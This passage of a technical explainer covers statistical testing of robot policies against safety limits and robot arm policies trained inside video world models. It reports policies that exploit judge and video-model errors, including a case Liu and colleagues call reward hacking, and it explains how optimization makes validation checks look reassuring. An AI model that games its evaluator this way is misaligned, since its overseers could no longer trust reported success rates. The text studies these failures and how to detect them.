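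This version was much stricter about costs and was the only one that generally met the limit when the old policy was unsafe, but it earned less reward when data were scarce. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robot control, where the plain version frequently broke the limit even though 80% of the recorded trajectories were safe.

The upper bound still can't replace a separate test. Engineers set ε by hand, and the related method CoinDICE, which does have a formula for ε, guarantees its bound only for large samples. Training also searches for policies with a low bound, which favours policies whose bound is below their true cost. Lee and colleagues report costs averaged across problems, so a method that meets the limit on average may still exceed it in many individual problems. The robot company could use COptiDICE to choose its candidate, then test that candidate on data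 not used in training.

### How many trips a test needs

Suppose the company also has a limit on blocked cycle paths: a robot may block one on at most 8% of its trips. Each trip either includes a breach or doesn't. In a trial of the new policy, robots block a cycle path on 5% of trips. The number of trips needed to show that the true rate is under 8% follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any independent outcomes between 0 and 1:

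$$n \ge \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2\,(L-\hat p)^2}$$

L is the limit, p̂ is the observed rate, and k is the number of policies that the bound has to cover at once. With L = 0.08, p̂ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Policies covered | Trips needed under each tested policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,665 |
| 20 | 3,329 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,340 |

Testing 20 candidates instead of one doubles the number of trips needed per candidate. Each candidate needs its own trips, so the total is 66,580. Only a method that can score many policies on the same records avoids multiplying the trips by the number of candidates.

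These figures assume an observed rate of 5%. A policy with a true rate of 5% would have a higher observed rate about half the time, and would then fail. By the same inequality, giving such a policy a 95% chance of passing requires 6,658 trips for a single candidate.

A bound that covers a million policies requires only 5.6 times as many trips as a bound for one. It holds for whichever of the million policies training picks, so the same records can be used for training and testing. But someone has to fix the list of policies in advance, and for neural networks the list is enormous. The small controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained to dodge fireballs has 1,088 weights. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 34,816 possible controllers, and a bound that covers them all requires 13.4 million trips. More refined methods can reduce this number by treating policies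 that behave almost identically as one.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires many more trips than necessary when breaches are rare. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only about 250 trips to separate 5% from 8%. The difference is greater for the company's main limit. If the limit is near-collisions on 8 trips per thousand and the observed rate is 5 per thousand, Hoeffding's inequality requires 166,430 trips, while the exact calculation requires about 2,600.

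All these numbers rest on the assumption that trips are independent. If a wet day makes every robot more likely to block a cycle path, a thousand trips on one day provide less information than a thousand trips on different days.

### Using trips made under another policy

The trips in the table have to be made under the policy being tested, which requires a street trial. The company can use its old logs instead if it weights them, but each weighted outcome can then be as large as the largest weight. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of trips needed grows with the square of that weight. In the earlier example, a trip on which the robot took the road at one blocked pavement had a weight of 5, which raises the requirement from 1,665 trips to 41,608. With two blocked pavements, the largest weight is 25, and the company needs more than a million trips.

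Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest weight, however rare it is. A less pessimistic rule of thumb divides the number of logged trips by the average squared weight to estimate roughly how many trips under the new policy would be as informative as the logs. The table applies this rule to 50,000 logged trips under an old policy that took the road at 10% of blocked pavements.

| Blocked pavements per trip | New policy takes the road 50% of the time | New policy takes the road 20% of the time |
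|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 2,333 | 36,450 |
| 5 | 302 | 29,525 |
| 10 | 2 | 17,434 |

The weights multiply at every choice, so a moderate change in policy can make the logs almost useless for long trips. With ten blocked pavements per trip, 50,000 logged trips give about as much information about the bolder policy as two trips taken under it.

The company's actual logs contain only 100 trips on which a robot left the kerb. If the company holds back half of them and finds no near-collisions in those 50, the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate after leaving the kerb is still 5.8%. A policy that leaves the kerb on half of its trips could then cause near-collisions on as many as 29 trips per thousand from this manoeuvre alone, so a sound test would return "no solution found".

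### Correcting a model with recorded outcomes

Doubly robust estimates can get more out of the same records. In refugee placement, the correction applied to a single decision. For a robot's trip, engineers apply it at each step, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[c_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

V̂(s_t) is the model's prediction of the new policy's cost from state s_t onwards, and Q̂(s_t, a_t) is the same prediction if the robot first takes the recorded action a_t. ρ_t is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

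As with a single decision, either the model or the weights must be right, and the company must fit the model and choose the policy without using the test records.

A model too inaccurate to choose a policy can still help test one. In the diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a differently configured simulated patient to reduce the noise in their estimates. The best settings for that patient would often have caused dangerously low blood sugar in the actual subject. Even so, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm made harmful changes less often with the simulated patient's predictions than without them, and in well under 5% of runs either way.

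The robot company would gain less from such a model. A simulator can predict much of a day's blood sugar from the meals and doses, but few models can predict which trip will end in a rare event. Suppose each trip has one blocked pavement and a 5% chance of a breach, and the old and bolder new policies are the same as in the table. A model that predicts exactly 5% for each trip reduces the variance of the weighted estimate by only about 3%. If the chance were 34%, as for refugees finding work, an equally accurate model would reduce the variance by 25%.

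### How test data become training data

Held-back data stay independent of the policy only as long as nobody uses them to improve the policy. Suppose each trip involves one of 100 types of situation, and the robot has three manoeuvres to choose from in each. Every manoeuvre leads to a breach 9% of the time, so no policy meets the limit of 8%. The held-back data include 17 trips for each of the 300 combinations of situation and manoeuvre. Any policy that assigns one manoeuvre to each situation therefore has 1,700 matching trips, which is enough for a margin of 3 percentage points.

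The engineers test a policy and see its estimated breach rate. They change the manoeuvre in one situation, test again, and keep the change if the estimated rate has fallen. After 201 tests, they have found the manoeuvre with the fewest recorded breaches in each situation. The policy that combines these manoeuvres has an estimated breach rate of about 3.6%. With the margin added, its upper bound is 6.6%, so it passes easily, although its true rate is still 9%.

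Adjusting the bound for 201 tests raises it to only 8.6%, still below the true rate. The result of each test helped determine the next policy, so the bound has to cover every policy the engineers could have reached. There are 3^100 such policies, and the corresponding bound is 22%.

A stricter procedure avoids most of this penalty. If the engineers learn only that a candidate has failed, and stop as soon as one passes, they need to adjust only for the maximum number of attempts. Before each new attempt, they know only that every earlier candidate failed, so the test data can't influence what they try next. Twenty attempts require the 3,329 trips per candidate in the earlier table. But the engineers must not look at a failed candidate's scores or the trips on which it failed, even though this information would help them fix it.

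Thomas and colleagues leave open whether it is better to test one candidate or several. For testing several, they suggest techniques such as the reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the held-back data, for instance by adding noise to the results.

### Training a policy that can pass the test

If a policy is too different from the old one, you can't tell from the logs whether it is safe, however good it is. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* therefore takes the later test into account when choosing the policy. The test checks whether the new policy is better than the old one. Its result is a z-score, the estimated improvement divided by its standard error, and a higher z-score is stronger evidence of improvement.

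The method finds the policies that offer the best trade-offs between expected improvement and expected z-score. With two options, such as mailing a catalogue or not, it raises the probability of mailing to customer n by

$$\alpha_n = \min\left\{\frac{N\zeta\,\tau_n}{2\,\eta_n},\ 1-\pi^{\text{old}}_n\right\}$$

if the catalogue is expected to help. Here τ_n is the expected benefit, η_n is the variance of its weighted estimate, N is the number of customers, and π_n^old is the old probability of mailing. A larger ζ moves the policy further from the old one. The policy therefore changes most for customers whose benefit is large and easy to measure.

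One of the paper's examples has two customers who benefit equally from a catalogue but whose profits vary by different amounts. Suppose the benefit is $2 each, the standard deviations are $1 and 10 cents, and the old policy tossed a fair coin for each customer. Mailing to both gains an average of $1 per customer over the coin toss, with an expected z-score of 1.99. The policy with the highest expected z-score always mails to the more predictable customer but mails to the other only 50.5% of the time. It gains about 50 cents per customer on average, but its expected z-score is 10.05 because leaving the less predictable customer's treatment almost unchanged removes most of that customer's noise from the comparison.

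Such policies nearly always keep some randomness, unlike the policy with the highest expected gain. That policy's z-score can even fall as the company adds customers, if their outcomes vary enough.

Engineers calculate the trade-offs using benefits and variances predicted by a model fitted to separate training data. They may also look at the characteristics of the customers in the test data, but not at what those customers received or how they responded. The paper proves that the weighted estimate then remains unbiased. A bad model will lead to a worse policy, but the test will still be valid.

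The method covers single decisions and tests for improvement, but the robot company needs to test long trips against a cost limit. The same reasoning would favour the more cautious policy in the table above. On trips with ten blocked pavements, a policy that takes the road 20% of the time is slower than one that takes it half the time, but the logs give it an effective sample size of 17,434 trips instead of two. Staying close to the old policy makes the cost easier to measure, but the cost can still be high, as Lee and colleagues found with old policies that broke the limit.

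### Choosing an estimator with held-back data

The company must also choose whether to estimate its chosen policy's cost with a model, weights, or a combination of the two. Picking the method that gives the lowest cost would reintroduce the selection bias. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) instead choose the method by cross-validation, which many researchers had considered unworkable for off-policy evaluation because the policy's true value is unknown.

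One procedure for choosing among estimation methods divides the logs at random into two parts. It calculates each method's estimate on the first part and an unbiased estimate of the same policy's value, such as a weighted average, on the second. It squares the difference between the two, repeats this for many random divisions, and averages the results for each method. To avoid choosing a method that did well by chance, it adds one standard error to each average and picks the method with the lowest total. That method then produces the final estimate from all the logs.

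The noisier of the two estimates gets more of the data. If the unbiased estimate has four times the variance of the one being checked, it gets 80% of the records. Cief and colleagues tested the procedure on nine public datasets converted into single-decision problems. They report that it chose more accurately than earlier techniques.

The procedure compares ways of estimating the value of one fixed policy, so the company would have to run it on data it hadn't used to train that policy. The procedure could reveal that a model is badly wrong about the road, because the recorded outcomes would keep differing from the model's predictions. But it can also select a slightly biased model because the model's estimates vary less, and such an estimate doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the limit. If the weights are very large, the unbiased estimate is too noisy to distinguish a good model from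 a bad one, and the company needs trips under the new policy to do so.

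## Robot policies trained in video models and then run on real robots

Testing a new policy is less dangerous with a robot arm than with a delivery robot, because a failed grasp in a laboratory seldom hurts anyone. In 2026, several groups trained arm policies inside learned video models and then counted how often the policies succeeded on real robots.

### A video model and a judge

The policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for the arm and gripper. Most learn by imitating human demonstrations. Improving them by reinforcement learning can take thousands more attempts, and with a real arm, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt.

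A video world model can simulate a robot arm and its surroundings. It takes the latest camera frames and the policy's next few movements, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy uses those frames to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Since a video contains no reward, a second learned model, called the reward model or judge, assesses whether the policy has completed the task.

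The in-model success rate can therefore be wrong in two ways. Let Ŝ be the share of generated attempts that the judge passes, S_video the share whose videos really show a completed task, and S the success rate on the real robot. Then

$$\hat S - S = \left(\hat S - S_{\text{video}}\right) + \left(S_{\text{video}} - S\right)$$

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the video model's error. Training raises Ŝ, whether by raising S or by increasing either error.

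A delivery company that trained its policy this way would have the same two problems. A pedestrian might fade from the generated video, much as the agent in the learned Doom game made fireballs disappear. Or the video might show the pedestrian clearly, but the judge might get the distance wrong. Either error would leave a near-collision uncounted.

### What one false success does to training

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between generated and real outcomes. In their main illustration, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the attempt fails in reality. They say the mismatch arises because the model continues from its own frames, so small errors grow, and because the policy drifts away from the behaviour in the model's training data.

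WoVR and the two similar systems discussed below all train with GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at a task and compares their rewards. In its usual form, attempt i gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

where R_i is its reward, and R̄ and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the movements in attempts with positive scores more likely.

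Suppose the policy makes eight attempts that would all fail in reality. If the judge fails all eight, they all score the same and the policy learns nothing. If the judge passes one, that attempt scores 2.47 and the others score −0.35 each, so training pushes the policy towards the movements that produced the false success. This is most likely on difficult tasks, where there are few real successes to offset the false ones.

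WoVR also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of steps up to the first success. Jiang and colleagues favour this because it gives more weight to short, decisive stretches than to long ones in which the video may drift. But it also gives more weight to false successes that come early. If two attempts have equal scores, a false success after 20 steps counts five times as much per step as a real one after 100.

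### WoVR's safeguards

WoVR's video model is based on Wan2.2, a published video generator with about five billion parameters. To keep the scene from drifting, Jiang and colleagues always give the model the first frame of the attempt along with the four latest frames. During training, they also add a little noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to continue from imperfect ones. They tested both techniques using FVD, a statistical distance between generated and real videos. For videos of 512 frames, the distance was 73 with both techniques, 77 without the noise and 124 without the first frame.

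FVD describes whole videos, so it can miss a small error that decides success, such as a gripper closing a centimetre too early. As the next safeguard, Jiang and colleagues identify roughly when the original policy starts to fail at each task, and start some of the generated attempts from recorded frames just before that point. The model then doesn't have to generate everything that leads up to it. Like MBPO's short rollouts, these attempts start only from situations that earlier policies reached.

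The third safeguard, called PACE, refreshes the video model with the new policy's own attempts:

1. Record 1,500 attempts by the original policy and fit the video model to them.
2. Train the policy in that model.
3. Record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and use them to refine the model.
4. Continue training the policy in the refreshed model.

These safeguards all concern the video, not the judge, which is a small image classifier that passes a frame if it estimates at least a 50% probability of success. Jiang and colleagues also tried a large vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10. With that model as judge, the policy learned faster at first but ended up about as good as with the classifier, and generating attempts took about three times as long.

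### Results in simulation

In most of their experiments, Jiang and colleagues used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, as a stand-in for the real world. The table gives average success rates over four groups of ten tasks. Each trained policy was limited to 2,500 LIBERO attempts per group, used either to train it directly or to fit a video model.

| Method | Starting from one demonstration per task | Starting from all demonstrations |
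|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| GRPO directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The rates come from LIBERO itself, so errors in the video model can't inflate them. They are good evidence that training in a video model can improve a policy more than direct training with the same number of attempts.

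Jiang and colleagues tested the refresh on two of the four groups, starting from one demonstration per task. With 1,500 attempts by the original policy and no refresh, the average success rate was 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from recording the improved policy rather than from having more recordings. Without the starts near the point of failure, the rate was 79.7%.

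They also plotted the in-model and LIBERO success rates during training. Before the refresh, the in-model rate could keep rising while the LIBERO rate lagged. Afterwards the two were more consistent. The gap before the refresh is direct evidence of the bias, and because it grew during training, a constant error in the model was probably not the only cause. They show the comparison only as curves and don't report the size of the gap.

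### Results on real arms

Jiang and colleagues then trained policies for two real arms, with three tasks for each arm and 30 trials per task. On the Franka Panda, a precise arm, the success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. On the AgileX Piper, whose position readings are noisier, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. The first gain is more than four standard errors, and the second is a little over two. WMPO's policies succeeded in 64.5% of trials on the Panda and 18.9% on the Piper.

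Jiang and colleagues left the refresh out of the real experiments for efficiency. Instead, they fitted the video model to attempts by several versions of the imitation policy, saved at different points in its training, to make the video model's training data more varied. For the Franka arm, they used six versions and 120 recorded attempts per task.

WoVR starts from the version that did best in real trials and reports that version's success rate as the baseline. If that rate comes from the trials used to choose the version, the baseline is subject to the optimizer's curse. If six versions each truly succeed half the time and are tested in 90 trials each, the best result will be about 57% on average. An inflated baseline would make WoVR's improvement look smaller than it is.

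The real trials show that the policies improved, but not how much the video model overestimated their success rates. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the policies succeeded at the real tasks inside the video model, so an 80.0% success rate on the Franka arm could have followed a rate of 82% or 99% in the model.

### A judge inside the video model

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the video model itself to predict success. It extends Cosmos-Predict 2, another published video generator, with a small network that makes this prediction from the same internal state used to generate the video. Training the two together improved both the video and the success predictions.

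Liu and colleagues also trained the model on near-successes, in which the arm almost completes the task but misses slightly. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples of a gripper closing just beside a cup. For each new task, they used about 50 successes and 50 failures.

The model was tested on recorded movements whose real outcomes were known, with 50 samples for each of eight tasks. The generated video ended in the right outcome 88.5% of the time, and the judge's verdict was right 87.25% of the time. On three tasks used for comparison, leaving out the near-successes cut the video's accuracy from 90–92% to 54–66%.

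An accuracy of 87% can still produce a large bias. If the verdict is wrong for 13% of successes and 13% of failures, a policy that really succeeds in 13% of attempts would have an in-model success rate of 23%, while one that really succeeds in 90% would have a rate of 80%. These errors arise even if the policy was not trained in the model. Training in the model can also increase the share of movements for which it wrongly predicts success.

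In one of the two real-robot tasks, an arm had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, a motion the video model did not simulate accurately enough. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. Even so, the real success rate in 30 trials rose from 26.7% to 40.0%. In the other task, placing a cup on a plate, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7%.

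### A penalty for unreliable video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, kept the design of WoVR's video model and added a network that estimates how unreliable each eight-frame piece of video is. To train this network, they had the video model generate frames for recorded movements and compared them with the real footage in appearance, depth and motion. They combined these three comparisons with a measure of image quality into a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. During policy training, the reward R from the judge becomes

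$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

People labelled 18 of 50 test pieces of video as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful piece, the network gave the hallucinated one the higher score 94% of the time. Poor image quality alone would have identified it only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, because the hallucinated pieces in this small test tended to look better than the faithful ones.

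The penalty affects training less than you would expect from its formula, because GRPO compares rewards within a group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the judge, one a real success with H = 0.1 and the other a false success with H = 0.9. Without the penalty, both score 1.62. With α = 0.3, the real success scores 1.90 and the false one 1.30, so training still encourages the false one. If the false success is the only attempt in its group that passes, its score stays at 2.47 unless the penalty removes the whole reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any smaller penalty.

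The network is also a third learned part that the policy can exploit, by finding false successes with a low H.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for WoVR without its refresh. The penalty helped on two groups and slightly hurt on the third, where α = 1 worked better than 0.3. Chen and colleagues write in one place that they chose α separately for each group and in another that they fixed it at 0.3. The main results match the fixed value. Choosing α by the LIBERO scores and reporting the best ones would have added its own selection bias.

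Chen and colleagues also tested the policies on a real G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. The difference between 32 and 27 is about 1.3 standard errors, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### What the three systems report

| | WoVR (Jiang and colleagues) | World-VLA-Loop (Liu and colleagues) | HaWMPO (Chen and colleagues) |
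|---|---|---|---|
| Model that trained the policy | Based on Wan2.2, refreshed in simulation only | Based on Cosmos-Predict 2, refreshed for the real tasks | Based on Wan2.2, never refreshed |
| Judge during training | Separate classifier | Part of the video model | Separate reward model, with a penalty for unreliable video |
| Source of the final score | LIBERO and real arms | LIBERO and a real arm | LIBERO and a real G1 robot |
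| Real trials per policy | 30 for each of three tasks per arm | 30 for each of two tasks | 20 for each of two tasks |
| In-model success rate | Plotted beside the LIBERO rate, not given for real arms | Plotted for the real tasks, apart from the physical results | Not given |

All three groups took their final scores from outside the video model. This makes the success rates credible, but readers can't measure the bias on the real robots without matching in-model rates. Liu and colleagues come closest to providing this comparison. They plot in-model success for the two real tasks and list the physical results separately, but don't calculate the difference.

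Even with both numbers, small tests could reveal only a large bias, because a real success rate of about 80% measured over 30 trials has a standard error of 7 percentage points. None of the three systems trains under a separate cost limit, so the delivery company can't learn from their results how well a video model would predict near-collisions.

### What a refresh repairs

After the first round on the real arm, Liu and colleagues added the new policy's attempts to their data. They retrained the video model from its general pretrained version and the policy from its imitation version, so the second policy did not start with the behavior the first had learned. The success rate on the real arm rose from 36.7% to 50.0% with the cup and from 40.0% to 53.3% with the cube. Together, that is eight more successes in 60 trials, or about 1.5 standard errors. The change is in the same direction as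 in the larger LIBERO experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

As in MBPO, the new recordings correct mistakes that the policy relies on. Suppose an arm has ten ways to grasp a cup, and each works half the time. The model's estimates of these success rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the same as if each rate were estimated from 25 tries. Training picks the grasp with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 65%. The researchers then record enough attempts with that grasp to correct its estimate to 50%.

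When training resumes, the policy moves to the grasp with the next-highest estimate, which averages 60%. After another refresh the highest remaining estimate averages 57%, and after a third it averages 54%. The policy's true success rate is 50% throughout. Each refresh removes an error that the policy was exploiting, but training then finds the largest one left.

The refreshed model therefore stops being an independent check as soon as the policy resumes training in it. Even before that, it isn't fully independent, because in WoVR 1,500 of the 2,500 attempts used to fit it had already shaped the policy through the original model. To get an independent check, the researchers would have to fit a separate model to new attempts alone and use it only for scoring.

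Researchers could also count the improved policy's successes on the real robot. If it succeeds in 70% of 1,000 recorded attempts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate doesn't depend on a video model. This works only if the record includes every attempt, rather than a selection of successes and near-successes. The count applies only to the policy that made the attempts, so evaluating it after further training requires new attempts.

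To refresh its model, the delivery company would have to send the new policy onto the street, perhaps with a person ready to intervene.

### Video models used only for scoring

Other researchers use video models, such as WorldGym (Quevedo and colleagues, 2025, 2026), to score policies trained elsewhere. Researchers can validate such a model by running several policies both in the model and on a real robot and correlating the two sets of success rates. Wu, Luo and colleagues caution in their survey of video world models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), that such agreement "provides assurance only under the evaluated conditions".

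Training a policy in the video model changes those conditions. In the invented example below, policies A to E learned from demonstrations, and policy F is policy C after further training inside the video model.

| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 55% |
| D | 70% | 65% |
| E | 90% | 95% |
| F | 60% | 90% |

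For A to E, the correlation is 0.99 and no estimate is off by more than 5 percentage points. The model's errors did not influence those policies. F's estimate is 30 points too high because training favoured movements whose success the model overestimated. The model also ranks F above D, although D is better. The correlation for all six policies is still 0.92, so even a validation that included F could look reassuring.

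Correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every policy, such as 20 percentage points added to each success rate. That error would matter to a company with a fixed success-rate threshold.

A video model can still help to check a policy trained in another one if the two make different errors. HaWMPO's video model has the same design and underlying generator as WoVR's, so the two may well make the same errors. A model based on Cosmos-Predict 2 would be a better choice, especially if researchers fitted it to separate recordings. Wu and colleagues recommend continuing to compare predictions with real outcomes during use, and having a fallback for conditions the model isn't known to handle.

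### How well data coverage predicts errors

It would help to know in advance where a video model is likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, meaning that models fail in situations that are rare in their training data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on recordings from 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals that need no real outcome:

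- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of generating a frame
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

They divided each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because more movement raises all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error.

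These signals measure the model's behaviour. Hansen and Wang also tested two direct measures of how well the training data covered a task: the distance to the nearest training examples and the number of training frames for the task. The table covers two types of failure, one where the model largely ignores the robot's movements and one where its video is no better than repeating the last frame. It shows how often each measure ranked a task with a given type of failure above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

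| Measure | Ignored movements | Diverging video |
|---|---|---|
| The three signals | 0.87–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Amount of movement in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Distance to the training data helps somewhat in predicting the model's error, but the number of frames is barely better than chance. For diverging video, the amount of movement alone does about as well as the three signals. The results are stronger evidence that the signals work as warnings than that coverage explains the errors. For the delivery company, the number of logged trips that include the road would probably be a poor guide to the model's error there.

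More data helped or hurt depending on how it was collected. Hansen and Wang used a planner to search the model for good movements on ten unseen tasks, and scored the planner's real performance from 0 to 1. Without new data, it scored 0.276. Fifty recordings per task raised the score to 0.362 if they came from experts or from people playing freely, and to 0.325 if they came from movements selected because the model's estimated prediction error was high. Recordings of random movements lowered the score to 0.228, and recordings in which the robot received no commands lowered it to 0.163.

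Even the recordings without commands made the model much better at predicting the test videos, but the planner did worse with the improved model. The scores come from three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results are further evidence that a model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it is safe to optimize in.

Hansen and Wang measured the 0.80 correlation on recorded behaviour, so it may not hold for policies trained to score well in the model. They studied only simulated tasks and leave open whether the results hold for larger models or real robots.
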